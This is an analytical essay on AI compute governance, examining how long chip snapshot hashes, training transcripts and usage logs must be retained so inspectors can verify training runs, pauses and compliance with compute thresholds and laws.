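At random moments, the chip's built-in software, called firmware, briefly stops the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy contains only part of the weights, called a shard. The firmware hashes the shard and either saves the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. In Shavit's worked example, each chip does this about once every ten days. The timing is random because a developer that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

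The developer keeps the shards and a transcript of every training run. Each transcript contains the training data in order, the settings and random seed, and regular checkpoints of the full weights. At first, the developer gives the inspector only hashes of the transcripts, which keeps its data and methods secret. The developer needs transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a single shard does not show how large its run was.

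Governments would also keep a directory of who owns each chip. Inspectors would pick chips from it at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching shard and transcript on a small computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would rerun a few segments of the training between consecutive checkpoints and check that the results are close to the logged weights. If they are, the inspector could use the transcript to check the run against the rules, such as a limit on total compute.

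Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Let b be the share of the developer's chips that took part in a hidden run, and w the probability that such a chip has logged at least one snapshot. If inspectors examine s chips, the chance that they find the run is

1 − (1 − b × w)ˢ

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly spreads a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a year. The run needs 314 chips at full speed, so b is about 0.3 percent. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 95 percent chance of logging at least one within 30 days. Inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month, for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For a run about 13 times as large, 60 chips a year would be enough. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the legal threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold isn't evidence of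 a violation.

Shavit's calculation counts only about 30 days of snapshots when estimating w. With monthly inspections, chips could therefore delete older hashes without making hidden runs much harder to find. The developer's transcript must still go back to the first step of the run, because the inspector needs to know how much computation came before the snapshot. An inspector therefore needs about a month of chip logs to find a hidden run, but needs logs covering the full period given by the formula to reconstruct a whole training history from them.

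Different parts of the plan fail depending on which records are missing.

| Missing records | What the inspector can still do | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes from the chips | Check whether the developer's transcripts are consistent | Linking them to particular chips and finding undeclared runs |
| The developer's shards and transcripts | Show that a chip held some set of weights | Identifying the run, its size and its training data |
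| The directory of chip owners | Inspect the chips the developer chooses to show | Knowing whether those are all its chips |

The law has to set the same retention period for chip hashes and training transcripts, since hashes kept for three years are of little use if the transcripts are kept for only one. Shavit would treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, but a developer that deletes a transcript as soon as the law allows has not refused to cooperate.

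Under the proposal, the developer keeps its transcripts until the inspector has examined them, with no set number of months. This works for a run that inspectors choose to check. But inspections are random, so inspectors may never check some runs, and a law would still need an end date.

Shavit leaves open how to detect every forged transcript. As a partial solution, developers can commit to their training data by logging its hash before a run starts. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during the run, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

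Reused bases cause another difficulty. Shavit suggests that every run start from random weights that inspectors can check, so that a developer can't present one long run as several short ones. A developer that continues from an old base can't meet that condition unless the base's records count as part of the run. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record that others can check with much less work than repeating the training. It makes no claim about where the starting weights came from, so that it can also cover fine-tuning. The record of a new run could therefore be correct without proving anything about the base's pretraining.

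### Retention periods in later proposals and current logs

Later work on verification gives more detail on what to record than on how long to keep it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors examining chip activity logs and training run records on site, so both would have to exist on the day of the inspection. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data center. They leave the retention period to whoever negotiates the agreement. The operator would keep the underlying data "for as long as the agreement requires", or for as long as it wants to be able to prove compliance.

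The researchers use a year as an example when estimating storage costs. A data center with 100,000 NVIDIA chips could send out 200 million tokens a second, and wrapping each one in 200 bytes of formatting would produce about 1,260 petabytes a year. At €500 per 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers estimate is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, and they think better data management could reduce it by several orders of magnitude. But it covers only the drives, and backup copies would require more of them.

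That example is about traffic with customers, which is far bulkier than a log of chip use. The logs that companies keep today also mostly cover customers' use of finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists 30 days as the default retention period for the logs OpenAI uses to detect abuse of its API. Google Cloud keeps audit logs for 30 to 400 days by default, depending on the type of storage, and customers have to switch on the logs that record access to data. Even 400 days, or about 13 months, would only just cover the typical scenario with a six-month audit delay.

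According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies typically have retention policies for usage records based on each record's sensitivity and its business or legal use. A billing department may have no reason to keep detailed records of chip activity after a customer has paid, but an auditor may need them two years later.

### Models without a release date, frequent updates, split runs and pauses

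If a developer never releases a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra so far, the hold period in the formula never ends. A 24-month log would lose its first entries two years after pretraining began, whether or not an auditor had seen them.

One solution is to let internal deployment trigger an audit. From 2027, New York will require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer that starts using a model internally just after sending one summary could wait three months to report it in the next. In a typical case, the records would therefore have to last nine months, to cover three months of pretraining, two of post-training, up to three of waiting for the next summary and one of audit delay. But a summary of risks may not identify each model, so the regulator might also need a list of the models in internal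 use. A stricter alternative would require developers to keep the records for as long as they keep the weights.

Frequent updates cause the opposite problem, because each update has an end date but all of them depend on the original pretraining records. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 came 347 days after the model's launch. If the oldest records were seven months old at launch, as in the typical scenario, they would have been more than 18 months old when the update came out, not counting any audit delay. A developer that updates one base model for five years would need to keep records for more than five years.

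Auditors could avoid this by certifying training at regular intervals, much as accountants close their books. Once an auditor has checked the pretraining, it could sign a certificate with the fingerprint of the base model and the total compute so far. Later audits would start from that fingerprint, and the developer could delete the detailed records. The certificate would also fill the gap that *Training Witnesses* leaves at the start of a run. But later auditors could not use the original records to answer new questions, such as whether the base model contained a hidden fault that nobody knew to look for at the time.

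When a developer trains one model at several sites, the site that keeps its records for the shortest time limits the audit. Suppose the imaginary developer had done 60 percent of its pretraining in one data center and 40 percent in another. If the second site deleted its records early, the auditor would find only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of a 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, and the model would appear to fall below the European threshold. The sites therefore need the same retention period, synchronized clocks and a shared way of labeling runs. A registry that lists only the type and size of each job is not enough because a developer could split one job so that it looks like several, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

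*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates of their own activity, which an auditor could add up across sites. Classification methods could also help tell pretraining from later stages. If several companies each contribute a small share of the chips, inspecting one company may not reveal much. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

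Checking a claimed pause requires a much shorter record, which only has to reach back from the audit to just before the pause began. But the record must cover every chip, because a developer could stop training on one cluster and continue on another. OpenAI's autumn pause began on 20 September 2026, and the company disclosed on 23 October that it had ended. By then, the first records of the pause were 33 days old, so a 30-day log would have lost the first three days of the pause.

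Compute accounting could then show that the developer did no hidden training, because the declared work would account for all the available capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a guard processor that could also confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

The same kind of check would work for a compulsory pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a pause by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The group's nine-month minimum age for models used in AI research needs few records. A fingerprint from nine months ago that matches the model's current weights proves that the model has not been trained further since then. The auditor would not need the pretraining log, but that one dated entry would have to be kept for nine months plus the audit delay.

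### When the retention period starts

A retention period can start when the chip makes a record, when training ends or when the model is released. The choice of starting point changes the period the law must specify, but not how long the first record must be kept, which is 22 months in the long scenario with a six-month audit delay.

| Start of the period | Required period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
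| Creation of the record | 22 months | Too short if the history is longer than expected |
| End of training | 13 months | Outsiders cannot see the date |
| General release | 6 months | Never starts for an unreleased model |

A retention period that starts when each record is created is the easiest to automate. The logging system can delete an entry on a fixed date, regardless of which model it belongs to or whether training has finished. But this also keeps later records longer than necessary. The system would keep the last entry from post-training for 22 months, although the auditor needs it for only 13. The extra time provides some protection if the developer holds the model longer than expected.

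If the retention period starts at the end of training, all the records of one version expire together, so records from the start of a run aren't deleted before those from its end. But the developer may be the only one who knows when training ended. If the duty to keep records begins only at release, a developer could delete them all between the end of training and release.

Current AI laws start their document-retention periods in different ways. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits developers that sign the code to keeping earlier versions of a model's documentation until 10 years after they put the model on the market. The documentation includes the compute and energy used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the European AI Office can request it. This preserves the developer's statement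 of its training compute but not the chip records that an auditor could use to check it.

New York's original RAISE Act required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, according to the National Law Review. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the legislature replaced that version with an amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but does not specify when that period starts. Publication would be the natural starting point, but a developer might count from when it wrote the information, which could be months earlier.

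The change also means that the retention period no longer depends on how long the model is in use. If a model is on sale for six years, a developer that counts from publication could delete the unredacted version of its launch documents while customers are still using the model. The original wording would have required the developer to keep it for 11 years.

Both laws apply these periods to documents that people write about a model. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to *Right to History* (2026), but that rule applies to high-risk AI systems in use, such as those in recruitment. Six months would also be too short for a training log, since the oldest record in the typical scenario is already seven months old at release.

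The most dependable rule would combine two of these approaches. The developer would keep every record for a minimum period from its creation, which the logging system could apply automatically. After that period, the developer would still have to keep the records of any model that was in use or serving as a base for new ones. An auditor's certificate could end this second duty.

### Storage, trade secrets and a margin for error

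Developers have two main reasons to want a short period, the cost of storage and the risk to their secrets. Basic usage records cost very little to store. If each of 100,000 chips logged one 200-byte entry every hour, three years of entries would take up about 530 gigabytes, a small part of one modern hard drive.

The transcripts Shavit wants are much larger, because each checkpoint may take up terabytes. If a developer saved a five-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 100 days, it would need 12 petabytes of storage, which would cost about €215,000 in hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues use. That is still very little for a training effort that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The record in *Training Witnesses* grows in proportion to the number of training updates.

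Logging only samples would save space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sketches devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. An auditor can use these samples to detect a false account of what the chips were doing, but still needs a complete list of chip-hours to add up total compute.

The need to protect trade secrets is a better argument for a short retention period. A full transcript contains the training data, settings and weights, which is nearly everything a rival would need to copy the model. The developer has to protect all of it for as long as the law says they must keep it. Some of the methods will lose their value as competitors catch up, but stolen weights could still be dangerous years later.

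Hashes reduce this risk because the auditor can hold them while the developer keeps the data. They are less safe for short texts, because someone could hash every likely text and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could find a plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens in under a month. Hashing longer stretches of text together prevents this, and a shard with millions of weights is far too large to guess.

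*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests giving regulators access to logs only after a set delay, so that developers worry less about leaking their latest methods. Unless the regulator secures a copy at the start, the delay adds to the retention period. With a 12-month delay and one month to collect the records, the typical scenario needs 20 months of retention instead of 8. Handing over hashes immediately and giving access to the data later would protect the secrets and let the auditor detect any changes made in the meantime, but the developer would still have to keep the data.

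Very long retention periods also create a technical problem. Hospitals, banks and drug companies routinely keep audit logs for ten years or more, according to *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025). Future quantum computers may be able to forge the digital signatures that protect today's logs, so someone could steal a log now and produce a convincing false version later. Operators that keep records for a decade would need signatures designed to resist such attacks.

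Keeping records too long wastes some storage and extends the security risk, but deleting them too soon permanently destroys evidence. The estimates behind the scenarios are also uncertain by weeks or months, which is another reason for a generous margin. Keeping each record for two years after its creation would cover the typical scenario with a one-year audit delay, leaving five months to spare, and the long scenario with a six-month delay, leaving only two months. Three years would cover every scenario without a reused base, though with no margin in the most extreme case.

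Three years is easy to justify for basic usage records because they cost little to store. A developer could reasonably ask to keep full transcripts for a shorter period if an auditor had already checked them and certified the result. Reused base models would still need the separate rule, since three years is too short for some of them.

If an operator copies each chip's log to an archive every week, the chip might need to hold only two or three weeks of entries instead of three years, enough to keep the records safe if a copy fails. In one version of Shavit's design, the chip stores almost nothing because it sends each hash to a trusted server and waits for a receipt before it resumes work. An archive also preserves the records when the operator sells or scraps the chip. The archive must keep every entry for the full period. If the developer runs it, the auditor needs a way to detect deletions,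 such as regular hashes of the whole archive filed with an outside party.
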